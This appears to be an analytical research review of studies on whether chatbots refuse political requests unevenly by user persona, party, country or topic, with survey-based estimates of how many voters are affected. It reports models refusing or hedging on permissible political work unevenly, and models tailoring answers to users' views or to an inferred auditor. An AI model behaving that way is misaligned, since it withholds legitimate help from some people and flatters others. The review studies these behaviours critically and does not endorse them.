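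The results for race were less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous personas 43% of the time and every other group 25% to 31%. On questions about Gaza, its refusal rate for Indigenous personas reached 72%. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White personas most often, though Scout refused Indigenous personas nearly as much (11.2%).

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, may be unusual. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gave several models 627 personas and a survey about abortion stigma. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 75.0% of the personas in the "Other" racial category and for 8.1% of the White ones. None of the other models refused. Llama's 29.7% result in POLI-SHIFT is therefore a poor guide to what most people encounter.

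GPT-6 Luna did much better, but the 5-point limit is less reassuring than it sounds because it is twice the model's overall refusal rate. The model could have refused about 5% of conservatives, 2% of neutral users and no liberals, and still met the limit.

Gemini's low refusal rate is also misleading because it leaves out hedged answers. Even after the researchers resubmitted failed prompts up to five times, Gemini gave no usable rating for 41% of them. Most of these responses gave an overview of the issue without picking an option. Gemini failed to give a rating to 47% of conservative personas and 37% of liberal ones. This 10-point gap is about as large as those in the Llama models and Claude Haiku 5.5, but a count of refusals alone would have missed it.

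It is less clear what these users lost. The survey questions asked for the model's own opinion, and many people would prefer a chatbot not to give one. A conservative who can't find out whether Claude favours military aid to Israel hasn't necessarily missed any information about military aid. POLI-SHIFT shows that a political label can change how often a model refuses to answer, but it doesn't show that conservatives get fewer arguments from either side.

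The results might not carry over to requests for information, because refusal rates depend heavily on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that, when prompts included personas, models refused between 0% and 87% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, no model refused more than 13% of requests.

Some refusals also disappeared when the researchers retried the prompts. After the retries, about 17% of prompts still had no usable answer from Llama 3.1 8B, and 12% had none from Claude Haiku 5.5. Users who think to repeat their question may therefore get an answer.

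### Refusing to give voting advice

Another persona test asked models for voting advice, as people might actually do. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users* reports an audit of 12 models by Jan Zilinsky of the Technical University of Munich. Each prompt described the user's politics in one sentence and then asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. The models refused in 51.4% of 1,440 responses. Whenever they recommended a party, it matched the user's description.

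The models refused in 14 of 240 responses (5.8%) when the user was "socially and economically liberal" and in 27 of 240 (11.2%) when the user was "socially and economically conservative". This suggests they were about twice as likely to refuse conservatives, but there were few refusals in either group.

Most of that difference seems to come from Gemini 3 Flash. It never recommended a Republican, so it must have refused the clearly conservative user all 20 times, which accounts for 20 of that user's 27 refusals. It recommended a Democrat only 10 times in the whole audit, so it must also have refused the clearly liberal user at least 10 times out of 20. The other 11 models, which gave 220 responses to each user, therefore refused the conservative user 7 times and the liberal user at most 4 times. Without Gemini 3 Flash, the gap would be between 1.4 and 3.2 points instead of 5.4.

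A user's choice of chatbot affected their chance of getting advice much more than their politics did. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 6.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 91.7%. Some models also had partisan gaps in opposite directions, which partly offset each other in the average. Across all the user descriptions, Mistral Large 3 refused users who leaned Republican 67% of the time and users who leaned Democratic 38% of the time, while Qwen 3 14B refused Republican-leaning users 22% of the time and Democratic-leaning users 37%.

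The audit used only 12 prompts, combining six user descriptions with two orderings of the parties. Zilinsky ran each prompt ten times per model, but with randomness set to a minimum, so the repetitions add little information. A few more descriptions of liberal and conservative users could change the results considerably.

The answer format is another problem. Zilinsky instructed the models to reply only with "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you", so a chatbot that would normally compare the parties and leave the choice to the user couldn't do so. Some of the refusals would therefore have been hedged answers in an ordinary conversation. The format may also have pushed some models into recommending a party when they normally wouldn't.

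Even a real gap for these users might not matter much politically, because committed liberals hardly need a chatbot's advice to vote for a Democrat. People without a party are more likely to be open to advice. *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models* (Zilinsky, 2026) reports that when users said they disagreed with both parties, models recommended Democrats 27.9% of the time and Republicans 15.1%. For people without a party, this lean in the recommendations could matter more than the refusals.

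### How the model's guess about the user affects the test

People rarely state their race or ideology before asking a question, and doing so may itself cause refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared prompts that stated the user's identity with prompts that only suggested it through dialect. In the two open models tested, stating an identity could raise the refusal rate, while writing in an associated dialect did not. Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words. If so, a test that states the user's identity may produce refusals that most real users would never encounter.

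A more realistic test lets the user's politics emerge during the conversation. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with different political views, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. In 60–90% of conversations, they moved toward the user's initial view. The study measured the content of the answers, but a tester could use the same method to count refusals.

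Leaving out the persona doesn't give a neutral result either, because models still guess who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models political survey questions and had them describe the person asking. In 94% of the descriptions, the models named a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, usually because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models chose the one more popular with Democrats 75% of the time.

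The models' answers also changed with the asker. They moved about eight times as far to the right for a "conservative Republican" as they moved to the left for a "progressive Democrat". Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left-wing lean in standard audits comes partly from models adapting to the auditor they infer. This seems plausible, though the models' answers were already well to the left and so had less room to move further left. A model's account of who is asking may also have little to do with how it produces its answers.

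The study measured political positions, not refusals. But if refusals adapt to the user in the same way, a prompt without a persona is a bad baseline. Suppose a model treats an unidentified user as a liberal academic. Adding "I am liberal" would change its refusal rate very little, while adding "I am conservative" could change it a lot. The tester might conclude that the model reacts only to conservatives, when it had been treating unidentified users as liberals.

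Comparing liberal and conservative personas directly is therefore safer. For a baseline, the tester could use several ordinary personas with no stated politics instead of a blank prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel tried a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American", and all three received answers fairly close to those for the blank prompt. Using several would at least show how much the baseline depends on the persona chosen.

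A harder problem is that a model might refuse more or less often when it infers that the user is a researcher. Comparing personas doesn't solve this if every prompt looks like part of a survey. POLI-SHIFT and the voting-advice audit both asked models to choose from a fixed set of answers, the feature that most often led the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested to guess that a researcher was asking. The refusal rates in both studies could therefore be higher or lower than those ordinary users encounter.

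### Testing in real accounts

Instead of inventing personas, researchers can test the accounts of real users, about whom the chatbot already has some information. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, Princeton researchers did this with 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts and recorded the answers.

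The extension sent ChatGPT each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT use information from a user's earlier conversations. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. Two AI models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

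With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The average shift was small, but some answers changed much more. When a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race, the answer went from 0 with memory off to −3 with memory on, where it recommended the Democratic candidate.

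The judges found only 2 recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In Zilinsky's audit, GPT-5.2 recommended a party in a third of its responses. The questions and model versions were different, but the audit's forced answer format probably explains much of the gap.

The Princeton result is about slanted answers, so it can't be used to estimate uneven refusal. A slant score could even hide refusals. If ChatGPT declined to explain a Republican candidate's position to a Democrat, a judge might well score that response 0, the same as a balanced answer. To measure refusals, the researchers would have to label them separately and compare how often they occurred with memory on and off.

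Testing with real accounts is still valuable, because the app may hold a lot of information about the user that an API test leaves out. A sentence such as "I am conservative" conveys much less than months of conversations about work, family and the news. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT infers demographic information about its users and retains their opinions, and users may not realise that it is tailoring its answers.

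The Princeton researchers note that even with memory off, a model can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data. Their comparison measures only what memory adds, so the full effect of who is asking could be larger. The results are preliminary and come from people willing to install the extension, who may not be typical ChatGPT users.

The same method could test for selective refusal fairly easily. Liberal and conservative participants would send the same paired prompts from their own accounts, with memory on and off, and the researchers would compare refusal rates across the four combinations of user and request in each setting. The main difficulty is sample size. If ChatGPT refused 3% of requests, 160 participants sending ten requests each would get about 48 refusals, or around 12 per combination. That could reveal a doubling of the refusal rate at best,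 and probably not even that, since refusals within one account are likely to be related. Detecting smaller differences would take thousands of participants or access to the developer's records.

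## Testing whether refusals depend on the country, group or issue discussed

A tester has to compare refusal rates across countries, groups or issues to detect a chatbot that avoids some subjects altogether. Paired prompts and persona tests can't detect this because they keep the subject of a request fixed.

This is harder than comparing political sides, because no two subjects are equivalent. Requests to mock the king of Thailand and the king of the United Kingdom can use the same words, but the two men differ in fame, in the laws that protect them and in how much text about them is in the model's training data. If a model mocks only one of them, any of these differences could be the reason.

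### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested this in March 2026 and published the results in July as *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers sent identical requests about ten jurisdictions to ten models from six developers. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In each jurisdiction, the Board picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general.

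The Board wrote seven prompt templates. Two asked for critical material, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. With five repetitions of each prompt, there were 14,000 requests. Of these, 13,524 produced a usable response, and the rest failed for technical reasons.

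Language-model classifiers then sorted the responses, and they agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390. The Board defined refusal broadly, so its refusal rates include hedged answers. It counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal, as well as an opinion that gave both sides without a yes or no.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. This gap of 20 percentage points is large enough to serve as a high case when estimating effects on a population, but it is uncertain. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of refusal are 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is probably so wide because the study compares only ten jurisdictions.

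The average also hides big differences between models:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 point |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
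| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 43 points |

Given the overall averages of 14% and 34%, the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, must have averaged very roughly 45% and 65%. They often refused to criticise any jurisdiction, but did so more often for restrictive ones.

Google's two models had gaps of 0 and 29 points, so a single company-wide policy on foreign governments is unlikely to explain the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate also varied greatly with the subjects tested, and was only 3% on Anthropic's paired prompts, which mostly concerned US debates.

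Local law doesn't predict the refusals very well either. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. Turkey actively enforces its laws against criticism of President Erdogan, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against him. Models may be reacting to how contentious a place is in their training text, and censorship laws are only one reason a place is contentious.

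The wording of the flyer prompt is another problem, because it described a protest in the country concerned and so reasonably implied that the user would hand out the flyer there. In Thailand, that could lead to prosecution. The Oversight Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia and can't get help with a flyer, but none of its prompts described a protest in Australia. Models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, which would make sense if the danger of a street protest contributed to the refusals. A follow-up could test this by requesting the same flyer for a protest in Brisbane and for one in Bangkok.

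The Board tested models, not the chatbots people use. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, opens by saying that Anthropic's chatbot would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. But the researchers queried the models through an API, with the cloud providers' safety filters switched off and a system prompt that told the model to follow instructions exactly.

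### Opinions, and the reasons models gave

When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems, the gap disappeared, and the models refused 41% of requests for both groups of jurisdictions. But the confidence interval is wide, running from less than half the odds of refusal to almost twice the odds. Two models also had sizeable gaps, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing more often for permissive jurisdictions and Gemini 3 Pro for restrictive ones. Still, most models either gave political opinions about everyone or avoided them for everyone, and the Board thinks developers probably chose this.

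Refusal rates for requests involving violence showed no significant gap either, at 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Rates this high leave little room for a difference. Grok 4 Fast, which refused less often, declined 61% of these requests about permissive jurisdictions and 89% of those about restrictive ones.

Although the models refused to give opinions at equal rates, the opinions they did give differed. They were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. This advice against protesting often seems to have reflected caution rather than sympathy for authoritarian rule. Of 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 such responses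 for permissive jurisdictions. DeepSeek's models were more clearly slanted. They never said there was a good reason to protest against any Chinese authority, and all 60 answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave to opinion questions about China were favourable.

The reasons models gave for refusing were inconsistent, which supports the Board's warning that such reasons are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes replying that it could not make such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers requested against Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, in response to a request from Australia, where those laws do not apply.

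The Board says it cannot identify the cause of the gap. Its list of possible causes includes biases in the training data, later stages of training, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. Training data could produce a gap without anyone intending it. A study in *Nature*, described by Fortune (2026), found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This influence can explain at most part of the gap in refusals, because the *Nature* finding concerns the content of answers and the Board tested only in English, where the influence is presumably weaker.

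For party politics, the main limitation is that the Board chose targets that held power. Its US requests included Trump but no Democratic challenger, so they can't show whether a model would criticise one party more readily than the other. A model that refused to criticise the president but would criticise the opposition would help the president in a contested election. The Board's results are more relevant to debates about foreign policy. If a party campaigns on a tougher line towards China, its supporters may have more trouble getting a chatbot to write a leaflet than supporters of a party that campaigns on schools.

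### Chinese models and questions about China

China is the clearest case of a government telling AI companies what to restrict. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, some from 2023 and others from 2025. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked, and events that it had censored on social media. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

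When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models whose accuracy the researchers checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

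Apart from censorship, the Chinese models might have refused more questions of every kind because the companies had less computing power, less money or customers with different preferences. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions out of the 145, such as those about regulations and historical events that the Chinese government lets people discuss. If such differences between companies explained the gap in refusal rates, it should have been about as wide on these questions. It was much narrower, because the Chinese models refused far fewer of them.

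This comparison makes general technical weakness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't fully rule out gaps in knowledge. Pan and Xu confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that information about it was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Topics that fail this check are also likely to be scarce in Chinese training data. The researchers' list of refusal phrases included "I do not know", so a truthful answer from a model that lacked the information could have counted as a refusal.

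English text contains plenty about the topics that China censors, so a model that refused only because it lacked Chinese sources should refuse much less often in English. All the models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Missing data probably explains some of the refusals, and deliberate restriction probably explains most of the rest.

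China also has rules that would produce this result. Regulations issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, and the internet regulator audits how their models handle sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the rules took effect, had by far the lowest refusal rate. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, though Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also account for its low rate, and that their study can't prove causation.

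So the refusals of Chinese models may well be intended, while the other gaps in this section probably are not. For example, no known law requires Google or Meta to protect the king of Cambodia from satire. But even an intended restriction can spread further than planned. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Companies outside China that build products on Chinese models could also pass the restrictions on to their users without knowing it.

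None of this shows how a model treats two competing parties, since the questions concern a one-party state and its critics. But the method also applies to domestic politics. A tester who finds that a chatbot refuses many questions about immigration could add milder ones, such as how visa applications work. If the chatbot answers those as readily as questions about other policy areas, it is reacting to the controversy rather than to immigration as a whole.

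### Monitoring the same subjects over time

All of these tests measure models at one moment, but developers change their models often, sometimes without announcing it. Dai and colleagues built a system called AI Watchman to track refusals continuously. It covers 421 social issues, 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these issues. Every two weeks, the system prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter every week.

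Average refusal rates in September 2025 ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. As in Pan and Xu's study, DeepSeek refused unusually often on topics sensitive in China. It refused about 31% of pages on those topics, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

The system also detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and it gave reasons such as "potentially dangerous procedural details". GPT-4.1's rate on abortion reached 30% soon afterwards. At the time, Texas legislators were debating a bill that would let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, and they passed it on September 3.

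These percentages are based on very few pages. The 20% for GPT-5 was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The Israel topic had at most ten pages, so its rise came from about four pages. Models also vary from one run to the next. Over the whole monitoring period, GPT-4.1 repeated 5.6% of all pages in some runs and refused them in others, a larger share than its average refusal rate.

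To check whether the change on abortion was due to chance, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat it properly in the other 12 runs. The refusals were clearly not random, and the researchers conclude that they had probably become more common. But the reruns were done later, so they could not show how the model would have behaved over 100 runs in August. The researchers describe no similar check for the Israel pages.

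The connection to the news is weaker still, and the researchers say they can only speculate about it. With 52 categories of issues and several models, refusals will probably jump in some category in any given month, and one can usually find a news story that matches.

The biggest limitation is that the task is unrealistic, since hardly anyone pastes an entire encyclopedia article into a chatbot and asks for it back. Length was the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, even after the researchers shortened the text and tried again. A user who asked how medical abortion works might have received a good summary from a model that refused to repeat the page. On the other hand, Wikipedia's neutral tone avoids the arguments and jokes that models may be most likely to refuse. The results are therefore better for detecting changes in refusals than for estimating how often real users meet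 them.

Even changes in the recorded refusal rate need careful interpretation, because AI Watchman detects refusals by searching for set phrases. GPT-5 worded its refusals so differently from GPT-4.1 that the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases. If a developer changed only the wording of refusals, the recorded rate could fall even though the chatbot answered no more requests than before.

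Cost is also an obstacle. One round of prompts cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Sending each page 100 times would give much more reliable results, at up to 100 times the price. It would be cheaper to run everything once and repeat only the pages where something seems to have changed, as the researchers did for abortion.

These results don't show a partisan lean. GPT-4.1 refused pages about US political figures most often, with Joe Biden first, followed by Trump and Kamala Harris, but the pages about Biden may have been longer. GPT-4.1 also seems to have avoided the whole subject of abortion, not just the side that supports abortion rights. When the researchers sent it the page "Anti-abortion movements" 100 times, it refused 75 times. Avoiding the subject could still matter in an election.

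### Swapping the group or the country

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2025) applied the template method to demographic groups. The researchers inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for toxic content, such as a blog post claiming that the group does not deserve education or healthcare. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

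The models generally refused more often when the target was a marginalised group. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the lowest. Among religious groups, all the models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists, and the rates for Christians and atheists were also among the lowest. Llama and Gemini refused more often for transgender people than for other men and women, but GPT-4o's refusal rates did not differ significantly by gender.

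Most developers would want their models to refuse all of these requests, so the gaps mean that some groups get less protection from abuse than others. The gaps don't show that anyone missed legitimate political information. But if group names trigger refusals, a lawful argument for stricter border controls that mentions Mexicans might also be refused more often, and critics of conservative Christianity might get help more easily than critics of conservative Islam. The study included no lawful political arguments, and all three models are now old, so both effects are guesses.

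*Poli-Bias* (August 2026) swapped countries instead. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the mirrored version, Ukrainian forces kill 106 Russians, and every other detail stays the same. The researchers asked seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, to classify such acts under international law, rate their severity, or argue for either country.

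For countries in conflict or political tension, the share of pairs in which a model fully refused just one version ranged from 0% for Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2 to 18.0% for Qwen3.5-122B. A model's overall refusal rate predicted this share poorly. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B each refused a little over a fifth of all requests, but when GPT-OSS-120B refused one version it usually refused the other too, so only 3.8% of its pairs had a one-sided refusal.

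Some models also rejected the premise of just one version, for example by responding that the events had not happened. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of pairs. The researchers think plausibility partly explains this, because a model trained on information about a real war may treat one version as believable and the other as absurd. Two further tests support this. One-sided rejections became less common when the researchers told the models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate, and Qwen3.5-122B's rate rose to 27.8% when they moved the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year covered by the models' training data.

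These figures count one-sided refusals in either direction, so they are not refusal gaps. A model that refused only one version in 18% of pairs could have favoured each country equally often. The researchers did not test political parties, but something similar could happen in domestic politics when a user asks about a hypothetical. Suppose one user asks for a legal analysis of a Republican president who refuses to leave office, and another asks the same about a Democratic president. If the model treats one scenario as more plausible, it might analyse that one and dispute the facts of the other. A tester could check for this by adding an instruction to accept the stated facts and seeing whether the difference shrinks.

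## Estimating who meets a refusal and whether they find the answer elsewhere

Tests like these show how often chatbots refuse. Estimating the political effect also requires the reach (the share of people who ask an affected question) and the unreplaced share (the share of people refused an answer who don't find it elsewhere). Surveys give a rough idea of reach. No known study measures the unreplaced share, so the evidence is indirect and comes from research on censorship, television news and web search.

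### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Surveys from 2026 put the share of American adults who use AI for election information between 8% and 40%. The country has about 270 million adults, so the range is roughly 22 million to 108 million people.

The 8% comes from the Pew Research Center (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, got 21% (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 40% comes from two American non-profits, the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, and the Algorithms+Elections Project cites it to show how much the answer depends on the question. In a fourth poll, *Views on AI in elections*, Verasight asked about politics in general. About 56% of adults said they never used chatbots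 to learn about it, which leaves about 44% who do.

| Poll | Date | What it counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | October 2026 | People who are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | People who have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| NCoC and Carter Center | 2026 | People who have used AI for election-related information | 40% |
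| Verasight | March 2026 | People who ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | about 44% |

Sampling error can't explain this spread, since Pew's margin is 1.5 percentage points and AP-NORC's is 2.9. The wording of the questions probably explains most of it. Pew asked what people were doing in the middle of October, so someone who had asked a chatbot about a primary in June, or who would ask about the ballot the night before voting, could truthfully say no. AP-NORC counted both past use and future plans, and people don't carry out all their plans. It also asked about "AI" instead of chatbots, so some respondents may have been thinking of the AI summaries that appear above search results. *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 60% of adults read those summaries.

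The two polls differ by a similar factor on a narrower question. AP-NORC found that 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. In Pew's survey, 40% of people who used chatbots for election information, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

For deliberate questions to a chatbot about an election, 8% seems a reasonable low estimate and 21% a reasonable high one. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives a British figure between the two. Based on a survey of 2,499 people, it estimated that 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. The 40% figure is more useful as a ceiling, or as a guess at future reach if use keeps growing. Only 33% of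 American adults had ever used a chatbot in August 2024. Pew's figure was 49% by February 2026, though Pew had changed the question slightly.

### From survey answers to reach

Many election questions are unlikely to be affected by uneven refusals. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey, says that 76% of those using chatbots for election information wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers, and 40% wanted practical information such as where to vote. A chatbot is unlikely to treat the parties differently when someone asks for a polling place. The risk of uneven refusals is higher when someone asks it to check a claim or choose a candidate.

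Those purposes don't include writing a persuasive essay or a campaign post, the tasks on which chatbots seem to treat the two sides least equally. People who ask for such things may not think of themselves as looking for election information, and neither may a student who asks for arguments against affirmative action or someone who asks in February why rents are so high. The election surveys miss at least some of these people, so reach for politics as a whole could be larger than 21%, even though reach for the riskiest election requests is probably below 8%.

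Survey results are also shares of people, while refusal rates are shares of requests. In the earlier example, a chatbot refuses 3.7% of right-leaning requests and 2.3% of left-leaning ones. If refusals were independent of each other, someone who sent ten right-leaning requests would have a 31% chance of at least one refusal, and someone who sent ten left-leaning requests would have a 21% chance. The gap of 1.4 points per request becomes more than 10 points in the share of people who are ever refused. The number of missed answers still differs by only 1.4 per hundred requests, so a calculation has to use the same unit throughout. Real refusals cluster on certain topics, which would concentrate them on fewer people.

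Very little public data shows how many political requests people send to chatbots. Anthropic reported after the 2024 elections that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US vote. Microsoft gave some usage data for its chatbot, Copilot, to the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which was studying three state elections in September 2024. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes clear spikes around each polling day, but of only a few thousand queries over four days, in states with well over a million voters each. Some users may have wanted the results rather than help with their vote. Both companies' figures are two years old, and neither covers ChatGPT, which is much more popular.

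### Who these people are

Younger people are overrepresented among those who use chatbots for election information. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using them this way, compared with 4% of those 50 and older. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, reports a similar pattern among voters: 21% of those under 35 said they would seek information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65. Young Americans vote less often than older ones, so chatbots probably reach a somewhat smaller share of voters than of adults.

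Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of Republicans and people who lean Republican use them, compared with 50% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. If both sides used the same chatbots in the same way, they would be equally exposed to refusals.

But the two parties' supporters may not use the same chatbots. ChatGPT is the most common, used by 44% of adults, followed by Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%) and Claude (6%). In the tests described earlier, Grok refused almost nothing, while Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% of requests for voting advice. If one party's supporters favoured Grok and the other's favoured Gemini, the second group would meet many more refusals even if each chatbot treated everyone alike. Testing a single model would not reveal this gap. To estimate it, a researcher would need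 to know what share of each party's supporters use each chatbot for politics, which is smaller than the share who use it at all.

### Gemini's election limits

Product-level blocks can affect many more people than a model's own refusals. The best-known example is from before the 2024 elections, when Google blocked Gemini from answering election questions.

AlgorithmWatch's study shows how researchers can miss such a block if they test a chatbot through its API. Between July 29 and September 30, 2024, it collected 598,717 responses to 817 prompts about the elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg, from Copilot, Gemini and two OpenAI models. It could automate its questions to Gemini only through the API, where Gemini answered. In the browser version that ordinary people use, Gemini was "extremely effective" at blocking election queries.

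The app's blocking may have helped users. The API's answers were inaccurate 45% of the time before the first two elections and 60% before the third, so a person whom the app turned away missed an answer that was quite likely to be wrong. Chatbots have since become more accurate, so a block today would probably keep more accurate information from users than it did in 2024.

Copilot's block stopped only about 35% of election questions in August 2024, and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch had reported the problem to Microsoft. The rate was about 80% for questions about election procedures but much lower for questions about parties or candidates, sometimes only 2%. An incomplete block can produce a refusal gap by accident, as Alexa's did. For example, if the filter recognised established politicians but missed newcomers, users could get answers only about the newcomers. AlgorithmWatch did not test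 whether this happened.

Google's current policy is less clear. TechCrunch found in March 2025 that Gemini still declined many questions about elections and political figures, months after other companies had relaxed their limits. By October 2026, Gemini was one of seven products in an analysis of 151,872 AI answers about that year's House, Senate and governors' races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). This suggests that Google has lifted or at least narrowed its blanket block, but it isn't proof, because researchers can collect answers through an API and can count refusals as answers. Someone who needs to know the policy for a particular election can test it by asking the app itself a few dozen questions, signed in and signed out, and repeating them weekly during the campaign.

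Google also changed how its search engine handles election questions. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American non-profit States United, was collecting data when Google began replacing its AI summaries with plain lists of links, around February 2, 2026. Before the change, summaries averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 links. Afterwards, many responses had only nine words and an average of 9.6 links. Spot checks on the same days suggested that Google still provided summaries for other subjects.

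The change was uneven. Summaries returned on some days in a private browsing session, while all 79 responses collected through an account with a history of reading election-sceptical material were links only. Google may have treated the account differently, but the timing could also explain the difference, because all the account's data came from after the change. By October the analysis Gardner describes included answers from Google's summaries, so they were appearing for at least some election questions.

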